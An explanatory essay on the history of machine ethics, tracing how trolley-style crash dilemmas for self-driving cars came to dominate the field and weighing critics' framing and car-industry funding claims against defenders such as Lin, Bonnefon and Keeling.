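# How car-industry money and crash dilemmas shaped research in machine ethics

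## Machine ethics before self-driving cars

Machine ethics is research on making machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use machines. For example, whether a bank may sell its customers' records is a question of computer ethics, while how the bank's software should treat a customer without employee supervision is a question of machine ethics. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) credits J. Storrs Hall with introducing the term in 2000. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped to organise the first international symposium on machine ethics in 2005.

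From about 2012, much of the discussion in machine ethics centered on crash dilemmas, in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and must choose whom to hit. Critics say these dilemmas narrowed the field. A further charge is that carmakers' money caused the narrowing, which needs separate evidence because a field can narrow for reasons unrelated to its funding. Assessing either claim starts with what researchers were doing before then.

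A research agenda is the set of questions that a field considers worth funding, studying and publishing on. Framing means presenting a subject through one type of case, so that some questions look central and others do not arise. If the standard case is a car about to crash, the obvious question is whom it should hit, and few people will ask how fast it was going a minute earlier.

Early work in machine ethics covered a mix of topics. The 2005 symposium's contents list, published by AAAI (2005), an association of artificial intelligence researchers, includes papers on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, what statistics could do for ethics, and a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

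### Machines that reason about ethics

The philosopher James Moor gave the field its most useful classification. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated a scheme from the previous year with four kinds of agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, intended or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time would count.
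- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the cash machine that pays out the right amount and the cockpit device that warns a pilot of the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation, apply general principles to it, and work out a resolution when the principles conflict.
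- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being and implicit agents too modest. He conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

This preference made it easy to overlook routine conduct, which makes up most of what a machine does and in which no single act looks like a moral choice. For a car, that means speed, spacing, yielding and reporting faults. Engineers can handle all of this well or badly without writing one moral principle into the software, so it belongs mostly to Moor's implicit category. Researchers who want to build explicit agents will naturally look for situations where principles conflict, because only there would such an agent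 do better than an implicit one, such as a well-designed cash machine. Moor's own example was a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and might have to decide whom to help first. His article mentions robotic cars only as evidence that robots were getting better at coping with open environments.

### The trolley problem

Moral philosophers already had many examples of conflicting principles. The best known comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The doctrine holds that one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not directly intend. To test it, Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge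 who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

In both cases, one person dies instead of five, yet most people approve of the driver steering toward the one and are appalled by the judge framing someone. Foot explained the difference by arguing that negative duties, which forbid us to injure people, are generally stronger than positive duties, which require us to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should injure as few people as possible. The judge, however, would be injuring one person in order to help others.

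Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley towards the one workman. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may. This leaves the question of why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. In the footbridge variant, the only way to save the five is to make a very large person fall onto the track. Lillehammer, in a Cambridge collection also called *The Trolley Problem*, traces that variant to a 1976 paper by Thomson.

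For philosophers, as Lillehammer explains, the trolley problem is to say why people judge two cases differently when both have the same death toll. A single tragic choice does not pose that problem. People also use the name more loosely, for any schematic thought experiment in which a few actors choose between a few actions whose outcomes are normally fixed. This looser version proved easy to carry over to machines. It has the form of a forced choice, a question or test that allows only a fixed set of answers, usually two bad ones with known outcomes.

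Foot knew her example was artificial. In real life, she remarked, one could hardly ever be sure that the single workman would die, since he might manage to cling to the tunnel wall as the tram went by. She deliberately ignored this uncertainty because she was testing a doctrine about intention, but someone designing a tram could not ignore it.

### Driverless trains as a first frontier

The trolley problem entered machine ethics through driverless trains, well before self-driving cars. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) opened *Why Machine Ethics?* with a runaway trolley and asked what a computer or robot would do at the fork. Driverless trains were by then common at airports and had begun to appear on the London Underground and the Paris and Copenhagen metros. They asked whether trolley cases could be "one of the first frontiers for machine ethics", and expected such dilemmas to become more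 likely as rail networks grew more complex. They also added a variation with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether the system should take the child into account.

This is thin evidence about trains, since Allen and colleagues cite no train that ever faced such a choice. They report that engineers considered automatic trains safer than trains with human drivers, and they predict that passengers would still believe that no program could handle some emergencies. They use the trolley problem to introduce their subject, as anyone who had taken an introductory ethics course would recognize it.

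The article's other examples are much less dramatic. One is a search engine that collects private data without the user's knowledge. Another is an experience of Colin Allen's, whose credit card was refused at a petrol pump near the Pacific coast after he drove from Texas to California. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home with no earlier purchases along the way, and a human agent had to lift the block. Another question in the article is whether a moral program should contain specific constraints, such as obeying posted speed limits, or abstract ones, such as never harming a human being. The article therefore included a rule for ordinary driving alongside the trolley case, six years before crash dilemmas became dominant.

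### Medical advice and medicine reminders

The Andersons took their examples from hospitals and care homes. Their first program, Jeremy, was named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, it multiplied a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that they moved on because utilitarian arithmetic could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. The trolley problem's choice between one life and five had thus already influenced which theory was used in a medical program.

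The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty takes priority. The Andersons wanted a program to learn the ranking from cases that ethicists had already judged.

Their system, MedEthEx, dealt only with cases in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 (seriously violated) to +2 (fully satisfied).

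Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an otherwise deadly infection, on the ground of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists' verdict was to accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives −4, −4 and +3. Anderson and colleagues trained the system on this case and three others:

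| Judged case | Better action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses drug that only eases symptoms, after false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy, convinced the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple facial surgery, apparently from depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

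Swapping the two actions in each case supplied four wrong answers to learn from as well. The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Write H, G and A for the differences in harm, good and autonomy between one action and its alternative. The rule MedEthEx found prefers the action if at least one of these conditions holds:

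- A is at least 3;
- H is at least −1, G at least −3 and A at least −1;
- H is at least 1 and A at least −2;
- G is at least 3 and A at least −2.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal meets the condition that concerns only autonomy. Trying again would give differences of +4, +4 and −3, and the autonomy difference of −3 is too low to meet any of the conditions, so the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient will die. The health worker should challenge a refusal only when it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either fail to prevent some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of good.

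There are 18 possible cases of this kind, and four were enough to produce a rule covering the other 14, a neat result on a very small problem. The correct answers came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The team had picked medicine partly because ethicists disagree less there than in other applied fields. The team showed that a program can condense expert judgments into a rule that people can read, but not how such a system would cope where the experts disagree.

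The setting was everyday, but the problem was still a forced choice between two actions whose effects on each duty were scored in advance. Machine ethics researchers already favored dilemmas before the field turned to self-driving cars.

The later robot work moved some way towards routine conduct, because it dealt with how often to remind someone over a day rather than with a single decision. Anderson and Anderson put a similar principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, which reminded patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered when the dose was due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. As the hours passed, the robot recalculated how far it was meeting each duty. It issued a reminder once reminding became preferable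 to waiting, and emailed the overseer only if the patient stood to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

Even so, the Andersons introduced the work as dealing with "ethical dilemmas even in seemingly everyday situations". In their opening example, two care-home residents quarrel over the television remote, and the robot settles the dispute in favour of the one who missed her programme the day before. The dilemma format could cover a wide range of problems as long as the settings stayed this varied.

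### Military sponsors

Funders with a particular interest had also supported robot ethics before any carmaker's money arrived in the 2010s. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) is the final report of a project for the US Army Research Office. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, aimed to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an ethical code into a robot's control software so that its use of force would stay within the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement.

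The US Office of Naval Research funded a broader study, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). On releasing it, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group (2009) at California Polytechnic State University listed legal responsibility, accidental deaths, proliferation and robot rights among the study's topics. According to a Moral Machines blog post, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), Allen and Wallach, from the trolley strand, served as consultants, and the study sorts ways of programming morality into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, a division the two had already used with Smit.

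In both projects the example came from the sponsor's domain. The funding may have determined that choice, but Lin and colleagues give other reasons for concentrating on battlefield and lethal robots rather than those used in manufacturing and medicine. They say that weaponised robots were the most contentious kind, that their use is inherently a matter of life and death, and that misconduct in war has political consequences. A researcher without a navy grant could have found these reasons persuasive. But the three also call it "particularly fitting" that the navy should support such a study, given the range of robots it was developing, and say they aim to guide military robotics research responsibly without encumbering it.

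The subject of Arkin's survey suited its sponsor better than the findings did. Of the respondents, 56% objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, in both open warfare and covert operations, and 66% wanted such a robot held to higher ethical standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots.

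## The case that crash dilemmas and car money narrowed the field

In the military projects, the sponsor's domain supplied the examples, but researchers elsewhere went on using others. Critics of the later work on self-driving cars say that one kind of example crowded out the rest. Put as strongly as possible, their case has five steps:

1. Crash dilemmas became the standard example of machine ethics.
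2. They rest on the assumptions that outcomes are certain, that everything turns on a single moment, and that the car works perfectly.
3. People who accept those assumptions overlook the design choices behind the car, the conduct of the company that makes it, and the transport system around it.
4. Carmakers gained from a debate in which people took it for granted that the cars would arrive and would work.
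5. Carmakers' money and invitations helped to keep that debate going.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the framing claim, and steps 4 and 5 the funding claim. Most published critics defend only the framing claim.

### The "who to kill" question

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, complained early about the attention given to the trolley problem, in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). He had used a version of the problem himself in 2012, to argue that a design question does not always have one right answer and that engineers should not presume to know it. But in late 2014, the question that journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often was whom a car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

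The philosophers Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion. In 2025, Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* reported that crash dilemmas were still among the questions that chief executives in the industry heard most often.

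In her doctoral thesis, *The ethical apparatus*, the cultural studies researcher Maya Indira Ganesh (2021) traces how this came about and gives two influential crash dilemmas. In one, by the engineer and philosopher Jason Millar, a child falls in front of a single-lane tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. In the other, by Patrick Lin, a co-author of the navy-funded study of military robots, heavy objects are about to fall from a truck onto the car behind it. The car can swerve towards a motorcyclist with a helmet, who is more likely to survive, or towards one without. Millar told Ganesh that he, Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall received so many interview requests that they shared them out.

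This evidence is testimony from people close to the debate, none of whom counted papers. Most of it concerns the ethics of cars, which is only one part of machine ethics. Ganesh connects it to the wider field by calling the ethics of autonomous driving a "capsule case study" in popular and expert discussions of AI ethics. According to the publisher's summary of her later book, *Auto-Correct* (Ganesh, 2024), the trolley problem has encouraged people to expect that machines can make ethical decisions from data, without human or social judgment. But she also reports in her thesis that the problem had become less popular in the media since she began her research.

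### Uncertainty and repeated decisions

The political theorist Heather Roff makes the most technical objection. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, starts from the mathematics that she expected self-driving cars to use, a partially observed Markov decision process. This is a model of a machine that must act again and again without knowing exactly what situation it is in. It has five parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, such as the positions and speeds of everything near the car;
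- a set of actions, such as braking or changing lane;
- a belief, which gives each possible state a probability in the light of past observations and actions;
- a reward after each action, which engineers define so that some results score better than others;
- a policy, which selects an action for every belief.

Starting from a belief b₀, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

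V(b₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff illustrates the idea with a tired academic who has a paper to finish. A nap brings an immediate reward, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early brings more sleep in total, so it is the better policy.

The trolley driver knows what will happen on each track and chooses once. A car's sensors have a limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer processes the readings. Each action also leads to another decision. Roff also cites the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who lists what trolley cases usually have in common: the outcomes are certain, the person choosing is an individual and not an institution, the victims are identifiable and close by, and nobody asks what would happen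 if the same principle governed a large number of cases. None of these features applies to a carmaker's software, which is the work of an institution and runs in every car of a model.

Basl and Behrends do not think uncertainty is a good reason to reject trolley cases. A philosopher can easily write one in which the switch has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, and ask whether this changes what the bystander should do. Basl and Behrends are right that the objection from uncertainty, on its own, only calls for better thought experiments.

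### What the training data should contain

Roff's stronger objection is that engineers who wanted a learning system to handle crash dilemmas would have to put it through hundreds or thousands of them and specify beforehand which result counts as right. They can use mathematics to find the best way to earn a reward, but not to decide what to reward, and philosophers disagree about that. As an example of how many mistakes such learning takes, she cites Carnegie Mellon researchers who let a drone crash 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. This part of her argument depends on the car learning this way, since a programmer could write a rule for emergencies by hand.

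Basl and Behrends base an ethical argument on the same fact about learning. They imagine two programmers on one team who disagree about training data. One wants to leave out unavoidable crashes because they are rare, and train the car for ordinary driving. The other wants crash scenarios to make up half the data because so much is at stake in them. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even make it crash more often.

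Even if both programmers accept the lesson that many people draw from the trolley problem, that one should save as many lives as possible, they may have reason not to train the car to hit one person instead of five. Suppose, hypothetically, that this training saved four lives in each of ten dilemmas a year but caused fifty extra deaths in ordinary traffic. It would save forty lives and cause fifty deaths, so the principle would count against it. The car that saves more lives overall might then steer into the larger group in a few rare cases.

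Basl and Behrends argue that designers choose for the whole range of situations at once, so a verdict on one situation cannot settle how to build the car. Their argument does not show which programmer is right, and they do not claim that it does. The answer depends on how much training for one kind of situation harms performance in the other, which has to be measured. They explicitly deny that trolley cases are useless, because such cases can still help people test the principles that designers then apply.

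### A car that fails to see the pedestrian

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. In *Enough With the Trolley Problem*, an article for *The Atlantic*, the media scholar Bogost (2018) used her death to criticize the assumption that the car works. Asking whether the Uber should have hit her or swerved off the road, endangering its operator, presumes that it could detect her and respond reliably, which was in doubt.

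Ganesh found a similar pattern in the fatal crashes she examined, none of which involved a car choosing one life over another. Computer vision failed to recognise something around the car, control went back to an inattentive human, and the human took over too late. She notes that such systems have trouble identifying cyclists and large pale objects against the sky.

Bogost argued that the differences between companies mattered more than the choice between victims. Uber's cars had apparently fallen short of the company's goal of 13 miles between human interventions, whereas Waymo, Google's sister company, claimed an average of 5,600 miles. Arizona's governor had let both companies onto the roads without significant oversight to attract research and jobs. Bogost concluded that the case was about regulation, corporate disclosure and transport policy.

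Some of Bogost's readers had replied that one death might be justified if it led to cars that saved thousands. Bogost described this as a trolley problem whose tracks represent time instead of space. He preferred another of Foot's examples, in which a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The numbers are the same as in the tram case, but the doctor would be causing harm in order to bring aid. He thought even this comparison was too favorable to Uber, because neither the company, the operator nor the state seemed to know how much harm the car could do.

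### Questions outside the crash

Roff's list of neglected questions extends beyond the vehicle itself. Engineers have to decide how a system balances objectives such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Delivery by self-driving car may help affluent households near good shops but do little for poor people in "food deserts", areas far from any supermarket. Planners might put up overpasses or even electric fences to keep pedestrians out of the cars' way. Shared vehicles might bring surveillance. She also cites the philosopher Allen Wood's remark that few people would face a trolley case if trolleys were safer, passers-by could not reach the switches, and signs kept people off the tracks.

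Smith thought the fundamental ethical question was "How safe is safe enough?" Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and self-driving cars might one day reduce that number, but people will also die while the technology improves. Someone has to decide how much caution is worth the delay. *Beyond the Trolley Car*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, raises a different concern about what happens to people's sense of moral responsibility when the machines work exactly as intended. Jaques (2019) argues most bluntly, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, that the trolley problem misstates the question.

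Lin, who defends such thought experiments, concedes part of this case. Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme* quotes him calling the trolley problem a great entry point for engineers with no background in ethics, but also warning that its fame and playfulness can keep people from thinking about other dilemmas and ethical questions.

These writers show that important questions exist beyond crashes, but not that crash dilemmas kept anyone from studying them. Roff cites work on urban planning, retail and access to transport for elderly and disabled people, so researchers were already studying some of these topics. The framing claim is more plausible if it means only that people kept working on such questions but seldom thought of them as the ethics of self-driving cars.

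### What carmakers stood to gain

Ganesh argues most directly that the industry benefited. She borrows the term "speculative ethics" from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann for writing that accepts an imagined technology without question and then works out its moral consequences. Discussing whom a car should hit makes it seem that a car able to tell people apart and choose between them is coming soon. Ganesh compares this with nanotechnology and genetic engineering, where, she says, concern about ethics ended up letting industry proceed with little outside interference. She also points out that crash dilemmas were good publicity because they got people talking about the product. In *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, an interview with Muravyov (2025), she added that people who dwell on what a technology could become do not have to account for how it is failing now.

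In her thesis she is more tentative about motive, writing that "perhaps" all this has been about industry finding ways to evade regulation by showing a concern for ethics.

Other critics come close to this position without adopting it. Bogost says that the trolley problem's popularity let people treat self-driving cars as "already present, reliable, and homogeneous". Carmakers might welcome that impression, but he does not say that they gained from it. In *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017), JafariNaimi objects to proponents who present deaths decided by algorithms as necessary to gain the technology's benefits. Streetsblog USA likewise objects to using trolley reasoning to justify staking hopes for road safety, and more than $100 billion, on a promise.

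Some evidence also suggests that the debate hurt the industry. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that a well-known public survey of crash dilemmas is an obstacle to self-driving cars. The working group that Smith mentions also saw the trolley problem as a barrier. Smith credits engineers at Google and the carmakers with openly admitting that serious technical hurdles remained and that the cars would not be perfect, so not everyone in the industry took the cars' competence for granted. Carmakers may have gained time with regulators and lost the trust of buyers, but nobody cited here has measured either effect.

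### Money and invitations

None of these critics (Roff, Basl and Behrends, Smith, and Bogost) argues outright that carmakers' money kept crash dilemmas going, so it would be wrong to count them as supporters of that claim.

Ganesh comes closest to linking car-industry money to the field's focus on crash dilemmas. She reports that Lin has consulted for car companies around the world and credits him with much of the trolley problem's prominence in the field, which he does not dispute. She also says that commercial interests cannot be ruled out as an influence on how people came to understand ethics in this area. But she does not say that a company paid Lin to discuss crash dilemmas, or that he would otherwise have dropped them. Lin told her that the connection between the trolley problem and self-driving cars was obvious enough that someone else would eventually have made it. Allen and colleagues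 had already applied the trolley problem to driverless trains in 2006. Millar blames the media for the trolley problem's prominence.

Ganesh's other evidence is mixed. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher working at a technology company, told her that such companies like having academics around and like "to be seen to be learning stuff". Broussard (2019) also writes, in *The trolley problem*, that Google and Uber hired philosophers to work out the ethical issues. But Ganesh says that industry largely ignored the trolley problem once critics had challenged it, which is odd if industry was sustaining interest in it. She also lists the carmaker Daimler among the funders of her own research, which is among the most critical on the subject.

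A more careful version of the funding claim is that carmakers' money affected which philosophers got attention, without anyone taking orders or changing their mind. Carmakers might have invited the philosophers whose examples engineers found engaging. The invitations would have made those philosophers better known, reporters would have called them more often, and younger researchers would have followed them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs evidence about who received what, and when.

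### What each claim predicts

If the framing claim is right, crash dilemmas should take up far more of the ethics literature on self-driving cars than routine conduct does. There should be little early work on risk distribution, meaning how a car's ordinary driving divides small chances of harm among passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers. The imbalance should also appear in work by philosophers who had no industry money. If research on speed, spacing and fault reporting grew as quickly as research on crash dilemmas over the same years, the dilemmas would have added to the field without narrowing it.

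If the funding claim is true, there should be a sponsorship effect, meaning that who paid for the work affected what researchers studied or found. Researchers with carmakers' money should have written more about crash dilemmas than similar researchers without it, and interest in the topic should have grown after the money and invitations arrived. The funding claim would fail, even if the framing claim were true, if most dilemma papers were publicly funded or written by unfunded philosophers, or if carmakers mainly paid for work on everyday safety. Proof that carmakers benefited from the debate would not change this, because they could have benefited without funding it.

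## The case for studying crash dilemmas

Defenders of crash dilemmas need to show only that studying these cases is useful, not that they deserved all the attention they got. Some defenders expect real cars to face unavoidable crashes. Others think the same conflicts between people's interests arise in ordinary driving, or that simplified cases can reveal moral principles that a car's designers should respect.

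### Crashes that braking cannot prevent

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter in a book supported by the Daimler and Benz Foundation, Lin (2016) argued that carmakers cannot avoid ethics by having the car brake or hand control to a human. Hard braking is dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Handing over control takes too long, because people in some simulator experiments needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds to react. When a pedestrian darts out in front of a car, a crash may be unavoidable. Lin concluded that besides crash-avoidance, a car needs "crash-optimization", which means choosing the action likely to do the least harm.

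Designers then have to decide whose safety to put first. A car designed to put its own passengers first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle or a child. A car designed to put other people first should hit a heavy vehicle with a good safety record, such as a Volvo SUV, which would leave Volvo owners worse off for having bought a safe car. In both cases the manufacturer has decided in advance what kind of road user the car will hit, and Lin compares this to a targeting algorithm.

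In Lin's case of the two motorcyclists, a car that minimises harm should swerve towards the one with the helmet. This penalises people for taking care, which is unfair however rarely it happens. Someone might reply that the rider without a helmet was reckless and deserves the harm more, but that is an argument about justice, not about the amount of harm. Lin also worries that some riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, but few would give up a helmet's everyday protection because of such a rare event.

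Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, disputes the premise that cars need to choose whom to hit. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how braking and tyre grip work and how little the car would know. If she is right, a car in a trolley-style situation does not need to rank potential victims.

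At least one company has nevertheless stated a priority for unavoidable crashes. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes *Delivering Safety*, a report by the delivery-vehicle company Nuro, which says that a vehicle with nobody inside can put people's safety before that of its contents. This supports Lin's prediction that manufacturers would need such priorities, although choosing people over cargo is hardly a dilemma.

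### The school bus

In another of Lin's cases, a self-driving car is travelling along a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round a bend, partly in the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and certainly kill its one occupant. With the bus driver and the car's occupant, a collision puts 30 people at risk. If p is the average probability that each of them dies, the expected number of deaths is

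30 × p in a collision, and 1 over the cliff.

Driving off the cliff minimises expected deaths whenever p is greater than 1/30. Lin supposes that p is one in three, which gives ten expected deaths in a collision. He then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people, so that six are at risk and the threshold rises to 1/6. He says that the odds are the same as before, but he now uses one in ten, and so concludes that the car should stay on the road. At one in three, it should still go over the cliff:

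| Average risk of death | Expected deaths, hitting the bus | Expected deaths, hitting the car | Expected deaths, over the cliff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 30 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The slip does not affect the method, but it shows how much the advice depends on an estimate the car would have to make in an instant, probably without knowing how many people were in the other vehicle.

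Lin does not recommend following the arithmetic. He says a driver might choose to die for the children, but it is quite different for a machine to make that choice when its passenger never knew it could. Even if the ethics and the arithmetic are right, he thinks the industry should explain them to the public beforehand.

Another of his cases is less dramatic and probably more useful to an engineer. A car has stopped at a junction to let children cross when a pickup truck comes up fast behind it. The car is programmed to avoid rear-end collisions whenever it can do so safely, so it turns right. This spares the passenger a minor injury such as whiplash, but the truck drives on through the crossing and kills some of the children. The case exposes a fault in a sensible rule for everyday driving without requiring anyone to rank victims by age or helmet use. A human driver might make the same mistake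 in a panic, but a programmer has a year or more to anticipate it.

### Thought experiments as laboratory experiments

Lin answers the complaint that such cases are unrealistic by arguing that scientists also create unusual conditions to isolate one variable. They have sent spiders into space to learn how weightlessness affects web-spinning, and the fact that spiders do not naturally live there is no objection to the experiment. A philosopher can likewise imagine a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, so that age is the main difference between them. Many people would consider hitting the older woman the lesser evil. Yet the engineers' association IEEE commits its members not to discriminate by age, so a programmer who acted on that judgment would seem to break a professional code.

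The analogy is good for the design of the cases. But a biologist can measure a web, whereas a philosopher has only people's intuitions, which may be responding to something that does not matter morally. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* argues that this is the more plausible explanation of why people judge similar trolley cases differently. The way a survey is set up can also produce the result. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) traced an apparent preference for treating lives unequally to a survey's trolley-type format. Even a reliable intuition about age would show only that age can matter, not how much it matters once speed, blame and uncertainty are added back to the case.

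### Trade-offs across millions of trips

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan begin with Moor's classification, under which a car whose designers aim only to prevent crashes is an implicit ethical agent. Such a car is "dumbfounded" when every path is likely to end in casualties, because it cannot weigh one kind of harm against another. They had argued in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that even very rare events will happen with millions of cars on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case.

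Their more original argument is about ordinary driving, and it would hold even if no car ever faced a dilemma. Rahwan told Prospect, a British magazine, that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can change the risks to cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. The change is tiny on a single trip, but it will show up in the statistics for thousands of cars driving millions of miles. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another whose accidents kill seven. They ask whether society would accept the difference, whether buyers would rush to get the second car, and whether regulators should step in.

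The ratios alone are not enough to answer these questions. If each car were involved in 24 deaths over the same distance, the first would kill 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. The second car would therefore kill five fewer passengers and five more pedestrians. But if it killed only one passenger and seven pedestrians over that distance, it would be safer than the first car for both groups, despite its higher ratio of pedestrian to passenger deaths.

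Bonnefon and colleagues compare such software to the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle. They write that many regulators banned bull bars for doing disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. American police departments were still buying them in 2018, according to Streetsblog California's *Outlawed Abroad, Killer “Bull Bars” Are the Hot Fashion Accessory*. Photographs showed a broken one on a patrol car that had struck and killed a man in Missouri that May. A driving program could shift danger onto other people in the same way, but nobody would see it by looking at the car.

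The statistical argument is a strong reason to study how risk is distributed, but a much weaker reason to study crash dilemmas. Researchers need crash records, mileage figures and simulations to discover that a car kills seven pedestrians for every passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues do not suggest that regulators needed a trolley problem to see what was wrong with bull bars. Critics such as Roff, and Basl and Behrends, could accept the whole argument and use it to support their view that designers should look at everything a car does.

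Bonnefon and colleagues connect the statistics with the dilemmas by arguing that people can debate trade-offs hidden in software only if somebody presents them in a form that everyone immediately understands, as a dilemma does. Otherwise, they say, engineers will keep making the choice. But they also say that most of the scoring rules for allocating donated kidneys are simple enough to show people directly, without invented dilemmas, and their own comparison of one car with another is at least as easy to follow as those rules. Their argument also assumes that people who choose between two certain deaths would apply the same values to small risks. Other researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments on ordinary driving.

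They have better evidence against Furey and Hill's charge that crash dilemmas turn people against self-driving cars. Among 264 Americans who had never heard of the dilemmas, half read three of them before answering questions about their attitudes to the cars, and half read them afterwards. The two groups did not differ significantly in their excitement, fear, sense of safety or willingness to buy. This makes it unlikely that the dilemmas scare people immediately, but it does not show what effect years of headlines might have.

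### Keeling's replies to four objections

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) asks which values a car's software should reflect, in ordinary traffic as well as in crashes. He defends trolley cases as one way to find out and replies to four objections.

Some critics say that cars will never face a trolley case. Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to have a real choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, and that a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. Trolley cases might similarly identify features that make an act right or wrong, and acts in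 real traffic can share those features.

Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If he is right, it must matter whether the car does the harm or merely allows it, as well as how much harm there is. He directs this against Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that "the main safety goal for any driver" is to avoid harm. But a main goal need not be the only moral consideration, so his example refutes a stronger claim than the one he quotes. Physicists also know when the gas law becomes inaccurate, for instance at very high pressure. Keeling has no comparable test for when a verdict about a trolley case stops applying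 to traffic, and he leaves it to critics to give a reason why it would.

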